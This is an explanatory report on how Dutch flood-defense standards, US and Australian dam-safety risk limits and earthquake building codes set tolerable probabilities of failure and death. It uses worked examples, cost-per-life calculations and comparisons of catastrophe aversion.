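On 1 January 2017 an amended Water Act replaced the design water level, which had been the main tool of Dutch flood policy since 1958, with a limit on the annual probability that a section of the defenses fails for any reason and causes a flood. Under the old rules, engineers checked whether each cross-section of a dike could withstand the design water level. *Implementing risk based flood defence standards* (Slomp, 2016) calls this the largest change in the assessment of flood defenses since 1996.

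An important reason for the change was piping, the erosion caused by water seeping under a dike. Raising a dike does little to prevent this, so a rule about water levels could direct money to the wrong work. Piping also helps explain why floods were two to five times likelier than the old standards suggested. According to the textbook chapter *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, the probability of flooding in the riskiest parts of the country was on the order of 1 in 100 a year.

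A dike's failure probability also depends on its length, because a longer dike has more places where the soil might be weak. If each kilometer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, a 30-kilometer dike would have a chance of about 1 in 330.

The law also replaced the single standard for each dike ring with separate standards for 237 sections, because a breach may flood a city or only fields, depending on where it happens. Most sections are stretches of dike or dune, but 22 are structures that shield other defenses behind them, such as the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. A section is usually 10 to 40 kilometers long, according to Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp's *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*.

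### Three tests for each section

The planners calculated the flood probability that each of three tests would allow, and the strictest result set the standard.

The test for individual risk guarantees everyone behind the defenses a basic level of protection: an annual chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000. This limit is ten times looser than the Dutch limit for industrial hazards. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* justifies the difference by treating floods as a more natural hazard that threatens far more people. The limit translates into a standard for the dike as follows:

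maximum flood probability = 1/100,000 ÷ (mortality × share of people not evacuated)

Mortality here is the chance that someone still in the area dies in the flood. In a shallow polder where 1 percent of those present would die and 90 percent of residents can leave in time, the dike may have a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. If nobody can leave, the limit is 1 in 1,000. In a deep polder with 10 percent mortality and no evacuation, it is 1 in 10,000. The formula doesn't include the cost of the dike, so where this test is the strictest, the law may require spending beyond the economic optimum in order to treat people equally, not to avoid mass death.

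The economic test uses the optimal flood probability for 2050 from the cost-benefit study. This test weights deaths in proportion to their number, so one flood that kills a thousand people counts as much as a thousand floods that each kill one.

Only the test for group risk gives extra weight to large disasters. Planners drew an F-N curve for the whole country and compared it with a limit line with a slope of two, the same as for chemical plants. They could shift the line with a policy factor, typically between 0.1 and 1 for floods, which reflects how voluntary the exposure is and what people gain from it. The curve for the existing dikes lay above the usual limits. With standards from the individual and economic tests, it fell below the line for a factor of 1, the lenient end of the range. The planners still proposed stricter standards for six areas with high group risk. This proposal is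 the clearest sign of catastrophe aversion in the 2017 standards, but it affected only a small part of the country.

The planners also considered what else a flood might disable, such as Schiphol airport, the northern gas fields or a nuclear power plant. The final standards range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year, and the strictest ones now apply along rivers as well as the coast. Once every section complies, a flood with more than 100 deaths should be 15 to 20 times less likely than before.

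### Loosening the standards

The law requires a review of the standards every twelve years. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025), a letter to parliament from the minister responsible for water, reports the result of the first review. The research institute Deltares found no reason to change most standards, and where it did find a reason, it was to loosen the standard. *Advies aan DGWB inzake evaluatie normen primaire waterkeringen*, by the Dutch network of flood experts ENW, stresses that the technical analysis is advice to politicians, who remain responsible for the standards.

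In January 2026 the minister announced the first changes to the standards in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026). On the northern island of Schiermonnikoog, the standard for two sections is to be loosened from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The original analysis had underestimated how many islanders could reach safety, and in the formula for individual risk, a tenfold drop in the share of people left behind loosens the standard tenfold. Most of a planned dike project there is no longer necessary. Regional officials asked for an exception for the islands, but the minister refused, arguing that the country can't afford unnecessarily strict standards because they would take money from dikes that urgently need work.

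The standards for two dike sections along the Waal in the Betuwe are to be relaxed from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000, close to the 1 in 2,700 that Kind had calculated for the Betuwe as a whole. The change will have little immediate effect, because builders have just strengthened these dikes or are doing so now, but the dikes will meet the standard for longer.

### Reinforcing 1,400 kilometers of dike

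All the main defenses must meet the standards by 2050. The national government and the regional water authorities split the cost of the reinforcement program equally. In 2016 Jorissen and colleagues expected the program to cover about 1,900 kilometers. The current estimate is lower, at about 1,400 kilometers, mainly because a section that fails its assessment doesn't need work along its whole length.

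After ten years, the program has brought 230 kilometers up to standard, or 23 kilometers a year. Finishing the other 1,170 by 2050 would require about 49 a year. Costs are also rising faster than inflation. In the 2025 letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat estimated that the program would need €14 billion to €23 billion up to 2050, or €10 million to €16 million per kilometer, while about €12 billion was available. It expected a shortfall of €2.5 billion between 2030 and 2036 alone. The water authorities have offered to cover half of the shortfall, and the national share has to compete with other spending in the ordinary budget.

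The shortfall extends beyond dikes. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that all the programme's measures for flood protection, fresh water and climate adaptation will cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, against a budget of about €29 billion. In 2020, 80 percent of people had the basic level of protection, and the programme expects only 83 percent to have it by 2030. The 2017 standards are therefore an imperfect measure of what the Dutch will pay for safety, because they have yet to find much of the money.

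The needs may grow further. In September 2026 the Dutch Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented a six-yearly review of water policy. According to *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (Deltaprogramma, 2026), the review concluded that the country could not continue on its present course because the climate is changing faster than expected. It called for preparations to begin now for replacing the Maeslant barrier, among other works. Verdaas wants spending on flood defenses, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1 percent of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 percent, according to *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The latest program (Deltaprogramma, 2026) keeps 2050 as the target date for basic protection for everyone behind the dikes.

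## Dam safety: the probable maximum flood and tolerable risk limits

Dutch engineers used a short record of high tides to estimate a ten-thousand-year water level, and accepted that the sea might one day rise higher. American dam engineers tried to avoid extrapolating like this by designing for a worst case, the probable maximum flood, which they have used for their most dangerous dams since the 1940s. The US has more than 16,000 "high-hazard" dams, whose failure would probably kill at least one person.

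### From a mason jar to a maximum flood

Estimating the probable maximum flood starts with the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible over a given area in a given time. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a study that a 2022 federal law called for, traces the idea to Ohio engineers working after a catastrophic flood in 1913. It also describes how analysts estimate the PMP.

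Estimates of the probable maximum flood begin with a catalog of extreme storms. Ordinary rain gauges often miss the heaviest rain in these storms, so in the 1930s and 1940s surveyors measured the water left in containers after big floods. A world-record measurement of 780 millimeters in four and a half hours, at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, came from a mason jar, and another record, from Texas, came from a cattle trough.

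The analysts then decide which storms could also have happened over the river basin above the dam, and move those storms there. This step, called transposition, depends on judgment and usually affects the estimate more than any other step. PMP estimates for much of the eastern US depend heavily on how far the analysts are willing to move the Smethport storm.

Next, the analysts estimate how much more rain the storm would have dropped in wetter air. They divide the largest amount of water vapor the air could contain at the storm's location by the amount it contained during the storm, and multiply the rainfall by the result. Suppose a storm dropped 400 millimeters from air that contained 50 millimeters of water, and the air there could contain 65. The factor is 1.3, which raises the rainfall to 520 millimeters. In mountains, they apply another factor, usually the 100-year rainfall at the new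 site divided by the 100-year rainfall at the old one. If the 100-year rainfall is 10% lower at the new site, the estimate falls to 468 millimeters. They repeat this for every storm that could reach the basin, and the PMP is the envelope of the results.

Hydrologists calculate the probable maximum flood from the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). They spread the PMP over the basin in space and time, make assumptions about how wet the ground already is, and calculate the flow that reaches the dam hour by hour. The dam needs enough spillway capacity and height to survive that flood.

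### A maximum of unknown rarity

The National Academies committee found no compelling physical or statistical evidence that rainfall has an upper limit, and real storms have exceeded past estimates of the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). In practice, a PMP is a very rare storm, and nobody knows its exact return period. If it were a true upper limit, no storm could exceed it and a return period would make no sense.

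Engineers can't get the missing probability from the storm catalog, because nobody knows which storms it lacks. Ordinary rainfall statistics don't cover storms this rare either. According to NOAA's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, a project page of the US weather and ocean agency, engineers shouldn't use its rainfall frequency estimates beyond the 1,000-year storm. The committee's rough assessment put the annual exceedance probability of current PMP estimates anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. So one dam that meets the "maximum" standard may be able to survive a storm a thousand times rarer than another dam that meets it can.

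The committee proposed redefining the PMP from an upper limit to the depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. To find that depth, scientists would simulate individual storms in climate models with a grid of about a kilometer or finer, and run the models enough times to produce even very rare storms. The committee expected this to become possible within a decade. Until then it recommended better storm data, computer reconstructions of the old record storms, and an adjustment for warming. Small basins will be the hardest part, because their greatest threat can be a brief local thunderstorm, the hardest kind of storm to observe and model. Half of the high-hazard dams drain less than 20 square kilometers.

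The committee left the choice of probability to federal and state agencies, but it did one revealing sum. If the agencies chose 1 in 10,000 for every high-hazard dam, about two dams a year would face catastrophic failure, which the committee thought the public would probably not accept. (The sum treats any storm beyond the design value as fatal to the dam, which is pessimistic.)

Progress since then has been slow. The law gives NOAA six years from the report to publish new estimates, and NOAA expects the first by June 2030 if the project gets full funding. NOAA's *Modernizing PMP DRAFT Partnership Engagement Strategy* (2025) warned that the existing funding would expire in September 2026, after which the project would need another source. In December 2025 the agency's project page still described the PMP as the greatest rainfall meteorologically possible.

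Some of the research is under way. NOAA's *Project Accomplishments* includes a 2025 study by Thompson, Hutchings and Konecky, who combined weather records with climate simulations that start in the year 850. They estimated that the July 2022 rain in St. Louis has a return period of about 530 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 370 to 700. That estimate is precise for this field, but a PMP storm is perhaps 20 to 20,000 times rarer than the St. Louis rain.

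### Estimating how a dam could fail

A better rainfall estimate would still leave out much of the danger, because dams also fail in earthquakes, through leaks, and in ordinary weather. Another drawback of the traditional standards was that a dam either met them or didn't, and one that could kill a single person typically had to meet the same requirements as one that could kill thousands. Federal agencies began to move toward estimating risk after several dams failed in the 1970s, including Teton Dam in Idaho, according to *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020).

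The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) explain the method that the bureau applies to 360 of its dams and dikes, the more dangerous ones. A team of engineers describes each way a dam could fail as a sequence of events. In one example, water seeps through fractured rock beside the dam and carries soil into the cracks, leaving gaps that grow until they join up. Emergency repairs fail, and the crest collapses. The team estimates the probability of each event, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the annual probability of that failure. Multiplying again by the expected number of deaths gives the annualized life loss, and the team adds up the results for all the ways the dam could fail.

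Take an invented dam above a small town. In one year out of ten the reservoir rises high enough to threaten erosion. The chance that erosion then starts is 0.02, the chance that nothing in the ground stops it is 0.3, and the chance that emergency repairs fail is 0.5. So the annual probability of this failure is

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0003

It would come with little warning and kill 100 people, which makes 0.03 expected deaths a year.

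The dam could also fail in a flood. The annual chance of a flood too large for the spillway is 1 in 20,000, and such a flood has a 40 percent chance of washing the dam away, so the failure probability is 0.00002 a year. People would have warning of the flood, so only 40 would die if the dam failed, which makes the expected loss 0.0008 deaths a year. In total, the dam has a failure probability of 0.00032 a year and an annualized life loss of about 0.031.

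Specialists estimate the chances of floods and earthquakes from data. The team estimates most of the other probabilities by judgment. Its members usually start from one-half or a historical frequency, then move up or down as they list the evidence. To estimate deaths, the bureau mostly uses fatality rates from about 60 past floods. These rates depend on how violent the water was and how much warning people had.

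The team then plots each failure mode separately on a chart of annual probability against deaths. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which also owns hundreds of dams, draws a cumulative F-N curve instead. So does the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates non-federal hydropower dams.

### The limits

All these bodies compare their estimates with similar limits. The Corps's figures in the table rest on the bureau's statement that the federal agencies share the same basic thresholds. FERC's come from FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), and the Australian ones from the 2003 guidelines of the Australian National Committee on Large Dams, as the Bureau of Reclamation reports them. (The Australian committee issued a new edition in 2022.)

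| | Basic annual limit | Limit for 100 deaths | Above 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million, however many deaths |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Separate category for very rare failures |
| FERC | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Case-by-case review below 1 in a million |
| Australia, existing dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000, however many deaths |
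| Australia, new dams | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million, however many deaths |

The bureau applies the basic limit to the probability that the dam fails. The Australian committee applies it to the most exposed person's risk of death, and FERC limits both probabilities to 1 in 10,000.

To justify the limit, the bureau compares it with the average American's annual chance of dying from any cause, which was about 0.009 in 2019, or 90 times higher. Two 1980s studies of American dams found between 1.4 and 2.6 failures per 10,000 years of dam operation, and work from the 1990s found about 0.8 for dams that had survived their first five years. So where few people live downstream, the limit requires a dam to be about as reliable as dams have been on average. If all 16,000 high-hazard dams were exactly at the limit, between one and two would fail each year, close to the rate that the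 National Academies committee thought the public would reject.

The limit on failure probability gets stricter once a failure could kill more than ten people. From there up to 1,000 deaths, the bureau's line keeps expected deaths at 0.001 per year, so a dam that could kill 1,000 people must be a hundred times less likely to fail than one that could kill ten. Because expected deaths are the same all along the line, it is risk neutral in the sense introduced earlier. The bureau describes it as holding dams with the potential for mass casualties to a higher standard, which is true only of failure probability. The Dutch limit line for group risk is much steeper.

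The bureau's line is flat beyond 1,000 deaths, so the limit allows more expected deaths per year as the potential death toll rises. A dam that could kill 10,000 people is allowed an annual failure probability of 1 in a million, or 0.01 expected deaths per year, which is ten times what the bureau accepts for a dam that could kill 100. A regulator strongly averse to catastrophes would have made the line steeper beyond 1,000 deaths.

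The line is flat for practical reasons. The bureau argues that past a certain point further safety becomes too expensive, and that without a cut-off, dams with a tiny chance of failure would compete for money with dams far more likely to fail. The Australian committee set a cut-off of 1 in a million in 1994 and loosened it to 1 in 100,000 for existing dams in 2003. It called its cut-offs the lowest risks that engineers could realistically assure. Many old dams were built with very poor technology and would have had to be abandoned if the cut-off had not been accepted. The dam regulator in New South Wales adds that estimates below 1 in 100,000 deserve little confidence.

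Dams that could cause a very large disaster do get extra scrutiny. Where 1,000 or more people could die and the estimated probability is below 1 in a million, FERC weighs the dam's benefits against its risks, looks critically at the estimate, and expects full compliance with its engineering guidelines. The bureau expects its teams to look harder for worthwhile improvements as the potential death toll rises. Neither agency quantifies this extra scrutiny, so it gives little indication of how much more either would spend.

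### What an upgrade may cost

If a dam's risk is above FERC's limit, the owner must reduce it to the limit regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the limit, the owner must keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), taking cost into account.

FERC measures it with the cost per statistical life saved. Owners calculate this from yearly figures, and deduct savings in running costs as well as avoided damage. Dividing the result by the VSL gives the disproportion ratio. FERC adapted these bands from the Australian guidelines:

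| Case for the upgrade | Risk just below the limit | Risk about 100 times below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Ratio under 0.5 | Ratio under 0.2 |
| Strong | 1 to 2 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Poor | 10 or more | 3 or more |

The published bands are guidance and leave small gaps. FERC strongly recommends that owners calculate the ratio but doesn't require any particular value. It doesn't accept an owner's lack of money as an argument, though it may allow more time.

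The invented dam has three times the permitted failure probability and 31 times the permitted life loss. Its owner considers three projects. A filter would trap the moving soil and cut the chance of continued erosion from 0.3 to 0.001. A new spillway, large enough for the probable maximum flood, would lower the probability of failure by flood from 0.00002 to 0.000001. A low wall along the crest would only halve the probability of failure by flood. Failure by either erosion or flood would do $500 million of damage, and the yearly cost of each project is 3.5 percent of its price.

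| | Filter | New spillway | Wall on the crest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $30 million | $60 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost | $1.05 million | $2.1 million | $35,000 |
| Expected damage avoided per year | $149,500 | $9,500 | $5,000 |
| Expected deaths avoided per year | 0.0299 | 0.00076 | 0.0004 |
| Cost per statistical life saved | $30 million | $2.75 billion | $75 million |
| Ratio to a VSL of $14.2 million | 2.1 | 194 | 5.3 |

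The owner has to build the filter, even though it costs about twice the VSL per life saved, because the dam is above the limit. With the filter in place, the failure probability is 0.000021 and the annualized life loss is 0.0009, just inside the limits. Any further work is then judged by comparing its cost per life saved with the VSL, and on that basis the case for the wall is moderate and the case for the spillway very weak.

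The spillway's ratio is so high mainly because little risk is left to remove. Any dam that meets the bureau's line and could kill between ten and 1,000 people causes at most 0.001 expected deaths a year. At the current VSL, removing all of that risk is worth $14,200 a year. Even a ratio of ten would justify spending only $142,000 a year, enough to pay for about $4 million of construction, plus the value of the avoided damage. Most major works on a large dam cost far more than that. FERC's guidance therefore implies no maximum on spending per life saved while a dam is above the limit, but a maximum of roughly ten times the VSL once the dam is below it.

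The ALARP test could change this, because FERC also tells owners to consider "societal concerns", which include a potential death toll above 100, a nursing home or prison just downstream, and a community that distrusts the owner. Where these concerns are high, the risk should normally be at least 100 times below the limit. If FERC applied this to the invented dam, even the new spillway wouldn't be enough, and the owner would be spending billions of dollars per life. This provision is the clearest sign of catastrophe aversion in American dam guidance. But FERC concedes that there is little guidance or precedent for bringing societal concerns into decisions about dams, and it gives them less weight than cost-effectiveness, the level of risk and the disproportion ratio.

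The bands show what a regulator would consider reasonable, which may differ from what owners spend. FERC noted in 2016 that there was very little information for comparing risks among American dam owners.

### How far to trust the estimates

France and colleagues point out that the probabilities in these analyses are mostly degrees of belief. Each dam has its own foundations and river, so engineers can't look up a failure rate as they might for a pump. The panel wanted the agencies to use historical data wherever possible, follow better procedures for questioning experts, and pay more attention to human error.

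The Bureau of Reclamation replies that an error of a factor of two or three in its risk estimates should rarely change a decision. It uses the estimates mainly to decide which dams need attention, and the team assessing a dam must also make a written case based on the dam's design, condition and past behavior. If that case is good enough, the Bureau can leave a dam as it is even when its estimated risk is above the limit. It can also repair a dam that is below the limit.

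This is a good defense of using the numbers to set priorities, but it works less well for the cost per life saved, which rises or falls in proportion to any error in the probability. Errors can also multiply along the chain. If the team overestimates each of the four probabilities in the erosion failure by a factor of two, the estimated probability of failure is 16 times too high, and the filter actually costs about $560 million per life saved instead of $30 million.

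Estimates of deaths have similar problems. The bureau based its fatality rates on roughly 60 floods, none of which suddenly inundated a very large city, where a precise estimate would matter most. The bureau sometimes uses computer simulations for such cases, and argues that a rough estimate of the death toll is enough for decisions about long-term repairs.

Counting deaths also misses some disasters. In February 2017 the spillway of Oroville Dam in California broke up. The dam itself held, but the authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The bureau has since begun to assess such accidents separately.

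### One method, three agencies

Oroville was also one reason Congress ordered the 2020 review. The panel judged that all three agencies were moving in a sound direction overall but were at very different stages. The Bureau of Reclamation had about 25 years of experience and had analyzed all of its 370 or so more dangerous dams several times. The Corps had screened all 715 dams in its program and studied about two-thirds of them more closely. FERC, which supervised more than 1,000 such dams, had completed two pilot studies.

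All three agencies stressed ALARP in their guidelines, but the panel saw no evidence that they applied it consistently and in detail. The bureau's 2022 guidelines partly address this. They extend ALARP to every dam, whereas the previous edition focused on very rare failures with more than 1,000 deaths. They also define it loosely, as a second look for remaining improvements clearly worth having, including "low-hanging fruit". The bureau acknowledges that teams will differ on what is practicable, so it has them consult its Dam Safety Office before recommending such improvements.

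The panel also objected to treating the limits as public policy. The agencies had set them carefully, by looking at other countries' practice and everyday risks, but without any public or political process. FERC says it acts on behalf of society when it judges a dam's risks, but the bureau now says its guidelines are not meant to represent what risk society is, or should be, willing to accept. The limits are therefore weaker evidence of what Americans would pay to prevent a disaster, though they still show what a cautious public agency considers defensible.

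### Paying for the worst case

The hypothetical spillway shows why critics object to building every dam for the probable maximum flood. It would cost $2.75 billion per life saved, and the same money could save far more people at other dams or outside dam safety.

There are reasons to keep the old standard for new dams. A risk estimate covers only the failures the team has thought of, and a generous margin may help with the others. Extra capacity is also usually cheaper to build into a new dam than to add to an old one. The Bureau of Reclamation starts every design from its engineering standards and calls it a misuse of risk analysis to remove a standard feature just to save money.

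FERC is more flexible about existing dams. It normally accepts compliance with its engineering guidelines as proof of adequate long-term safety, but it will generally accept a higher risk than those guidelines achieve if the owner can reliably show that the dam meets all the risk limits, including ALARP. If societal concern were low, the owner of the invented dam could install the filter and add the wall without ever building the $60 million spillway, even though the probable maximum flood might still destroy the dam.

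## How much collapse risk earthquake codes accept in new buildings

Engineers design most buildings for shaking that is far more common than the floods Dutch dikes and large dams must withstand. For decades the usual design-basis event was ground motion with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 475 years. *Towards risk-targeted seismic hazard models for Europe* (Monti, Demartino and Gardoni, 2023) still gives it as the typical level for protecting life. The figure came out of existing practice. According to the USGS page *Different Probability Maps*, it gave values similar to those California engineers already used in the 1970s.

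Large earthquakes are so rare in the central and eastern United States that 475-year shaking there is weak, and buildings designed for it are poorly prepared for a large one. So in 1997 the committee behind the NEHRP Provisions, the federally sponsored model rules that American building codes draw on, switched most of the country to shaking with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 2,475 years. It called this level the maximum considered earthquake, although stronger shaking is possible. It also changed the aim from protecting life to preventing collapse. The committee judged that a building could take at least 1.5 times its design motion before collapsing, so engineers design for two-thirds of the 2,475-year motion. On the hazard curve used below, that is roughly the 1,100-year motion.

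Near known active faults, as in coastal California, the committee capped the design motion at the shaking it expected from each fault's typical large earthquake. These are some of the most dangerous places in the country, and in some of them the cap was only 0.4 times the 2,475-year motion. With the hazard slopes that Monti and colleagues cite for California, a reduction that large would make collapse four to eight times as likely.

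### From shaking to collapse

*Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) explains why the annual probability of collapse varies by location. It would be 1 in 2,475 everywhere if every building collapsed at exactly its 2,475-year motion and never below it, but the level of shaking that will make a building collapse is uncertain. Two earthquakes of the same measured strength can shake a building differently, and nobody knows exactly how well it was built. Engineers therefore use a fragility curve, which gives the chance of collapse at each level of shaking. To find the annual collapse probability, they multiply the chance of collapse at each level by the annual probability of shaking at that level, and add up the results.

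A simple case needs only a few numbers. Suppose that doubling the strength of shaking cuts its annual exceedance probability to a quarter. On logarithmic axes this hazard curve is a straight line with a slope k of 2. (Monti and colleagues put the slope between 1.4 and 2.5 across most of Europe's earthquake zones.) Suppose also that the building has a 10 percent chance of collapse at the 2,475-year motion, and that its capacity follows a lognormal distribution with a spread β of 0.6. The 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the median capacity, as a multiple of the 2,475-year motion, is

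m = e^(1.28 × 0.6) = 2.16

The formula in Monti and colleagues then gives

annual collapse probability = 1/2,475 × m^(−k) × e^(k²β²/2)

= 0.000404 × 0.215 × 2.05 = 0.00018

or 1.8 in 10,000 a year, which is 0.9 percent in 50 years. The second factor is the benefit of the building's safety margin. The third is the penalty for not knowing its true strength, because a building that turns out weak is exposed to much more common shaking.

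| Shaking, as a multiple of the 2,475-year motion | Annual probability | Average chance of collapse | Annual collapses per 100,000 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | Common | Under 1% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 in 825 | 3% | 3.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 in 3,300 | 21% | 6.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 in 13,200 | 62% | 4.7 |
| Over 4 | 1 in 39,600 | 94% | 2.4 |

About a quarter of the risk comes from shaking weaker than the maximum considered earthquake. In a 10,000-year earthquake, which would be twice as strong as the 2,475-year one, this building would have a 45 percent chance of collapsing.

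Luco and colleagues did the same calculation with real hazard curves and a spread of 0.8. A building that met the 2003 rules had a 1.1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years at a site in the San Francisco Bay Area and a 0.7 percent chance near Memphis, though the design motions at the two sites were nearly equal and had the same exceedance probability. The Memphis figure is lower than any straight-line hazard curve could give with these assumptions, because the real curve bends. Across the country, collapse probabilities differed by a factor of almost four.

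The remedy was to set a target probability of collapse and work backward to the ground motion. NEHRP credits the idea to a 2005 standard for nuclear plants, for which Luco and colleagues cite a failure target of 1 in 100,000 a year. For ordinary buildings they chose 1 percent in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year, because that was roughly the average collapse risk in the western states under the existing rules. With this target, the mapped motion rose 4 percent at the Bay Area site and fell 19 percent at the Memphis site. American codes have since adopted the target, and a draft of the European standard, Eurocode 8, proposes the same annual probability.

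So the 1 in 5,000 target evened out the risk engineers had already been accepting, and wasn't based on the cost of a collapse or what people would pay to avoid one. It also depends on a generic fragility curve, which *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) found may understate the risk in some tectonic settings.

### Homes, assembly halls and hospitals

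ASCE 7, the American standard for loads on buildings, sets stricter targets for buildings that hold many people or that a city needs after a disaster. The 2010 edition was the first to state these targets explicitly, as a 10, 6 or 3 percent chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake (STRUCTURE magazine, 2015). The table uses figures for the 2016 edition from ideCAD, a maker of engineering software. The last column is calculated with the hazard curve and spread from the worked example.

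| Risk category | Typical buildings | Chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake | Annual collapse probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Homes and businesses | 10% | 1 in 5,600 |
| III | Schools and assembly halls | 5% | 1 in 8,700 |
| IV | Hospitals and emergency services | 2.5% | 1 in 12,700 |

A hospital has to be about 1.5 times as strong as an ordinary building to meet its target. Its annual collapse probability is then a little under half a home's and about two-thirds of an assembly hall's. A hall may hold several hundred times as many people as a house, yet its permitted collapse probability is only about a third lower. A risk-neutral line like the dam agencies' would require it to be several hundred times lower, so building codes are poor evidence of catastrophe aversion.

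The risk to any one person is still low. *Ethical and Efficient Infrastructure Resilience* (Porter 2019) puts the risk of dying in an earthquake in a new building at about 0.1 per 100,000 people a year for someone who spends 40 hours a week there, compared with 11 per 100,000 for car accidents. The earthquake figure fits the collapse target if about 2 percent of occupants die when a building partly or wholly collapses. This risk is a tenth of the Dutch limit for individual flood risk.

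The targets apply to each building separately, but one earthquake can shake a whole city. If 10,000 ordinary new buildings all just met the 10 percent target and all experienced the maximum considered earthquake at once, about 1,000 would partly or wholly collapse. ASCE 7 has no counterpart to the F-N curve for assessing total deaths across the city.

### Why wind and snow get stricter targets

The 2022 edition, ASCE 7-22, is much stricter about wind, snow and other non-earthquake loads. STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* compares the 1 in 5,000 collapse target for earthquakes with a target of 1.25 in 100,000 a year for these other loads, which is sixteen times lower. The comparison is rough, partly because the lower figure is for a Category III building, whose earthquake target is also stricter. The lower figure also refers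 to the failure of a structural member, such as a beam, that doesn't lead to widespread damage, while the earthquake figure refers to the collapse of a building, which is much worse.

The standard's non-earthquake targets also preserve past practice, since they were calibrated to the reliability of buildings already in service several decades ago.

Cost is the main reason for tolerating more earthquake risk, because reducing it takes much more added strength than reducing wind risk. If the seismic hazard curve has a slope of 2, cutting the collapse probability tenfold requires a building 3.2 times as strong. For Mayfield, Kentucky, STRUCTURE magazine gives ordinary design winds of 113 mph at a return period of 1,700 years and 118 mph at 3,000 years. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so a storm nearly twice as rare exerts only 9 percent more pressure. If that pattern continues,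 cutting the failure probability tenfold takes about 1.4 times the strength.

Haselton adds in *Resilient Design and Risk Assessment using FEMA P-58 Analysis* that strong winds, snow and heavy floor loads occur often during a building's life, while most buildings never experience a significant earthquake. An owner who pays for a much stronger frame will probably never need the extra strength.

Tornadoes complicate the comparison. In December 2021 a tornado badly damaged a candle factory in Mayfield with many workers inside. According to the new maps in ASCE 7-22, winds that strong hit a given building there about once in 100,000 years. The standard's first tornado rules cover only Categories III and IV, and for large buildings they use return periods of 1,700 and 3,000 years. For a Category III building in Mayfield, they set lower design pressures on the roof than the ordinary wind rules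 do, so they wouldn't make its main structure any stronger.

### Does it pay to exceed the code?

Saving lives does little to justify a design stricter than the current code, so the case has to rest mainly on reducing damage and disruption. At the U.S. value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, eliminating Porter's estimated risk of death would be worth about $14 a year per worker, or about $375 over a 75-year building life at a 3.5 percent discount rate.

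The largest American study, by the Multi-Hazard Mitigation Council, estimated that making new buildings stronger and stiffer than the 2015 code requires saves $4 for every $1 spent, on a national average. It estimated that adopting the 2018 code saves $12 for every $1. The savings from the 2018 code came to $4,300 a year per building, including $2,000 from avoided business interruption and $800 from avoided deaths, injuries and trauma. *Benefit–Cost Analysis for Earthquake-Resilient Building Design and Retrofit* (Zhang, Fung and colleagues, 2024), which reviews the study, describes both ratios as relative to the codes of the 1990s. If so, the 4 to 1 ratio is weak evidence of the return on moving from the current code to a stricter one.

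The council also didn't discount future deaths and injuries. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of a Building Code Change* (Noy and Uher, 2022) adapted the council's method for New Zealand, where a new hazard model will probably lead to a stricter code. Experts at Noy and Uher's workshop wanted to discount deaths and injuries like any other losses. Discounting at 3 percent a year over 75 years would cut the value of the avoided deaths by 60 percent.

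Strict design is harder to justify in some places than it is on average nationally. One study of Memphis, cited by Zhang and colleagues, estimated that complying with the 2000 International Building Code would cost $200 million a year and bring $17 million in benefits. But a federal study of the 2012 code found low costs and significant benefits there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in hazard maps, building types and categories of benefit. The maps alone could matter a good deal, because the 2012 code used risk-targeted maps, which had reduced the design motion around Memphis.

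Estimates of the extra construction cost vary just as widely. In Architect's *Damage Control*, one designer says that making a building earthquake-resilient adds less than 5 percent. A Turkish study in Zhang and colleagues' review found that three-story apartment buildings that people could reoccupy immediately after an earthquake cost 4 to 11 percent more than ones designed only to protect lives, while six-story buildings cost 21 to 29 percent more. The study still found that the benefits exceeded the costs, but it assumed that the buildings designed for immediate reoccupation would suffer no losses.

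### Designing for recovery

A building that meets the code can protect everyone inside during an earthquake and still be too damaged to be worth repairing. *Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that American rules almost guarantee that a large but not very rare earthquake will someday displace millions of people and hundreds of thousands of businesses from a major metropolitan area, a worse catastrophe than Hurricane Katrina. It calls for a public discussion of how codes should balance risk against construction cost.

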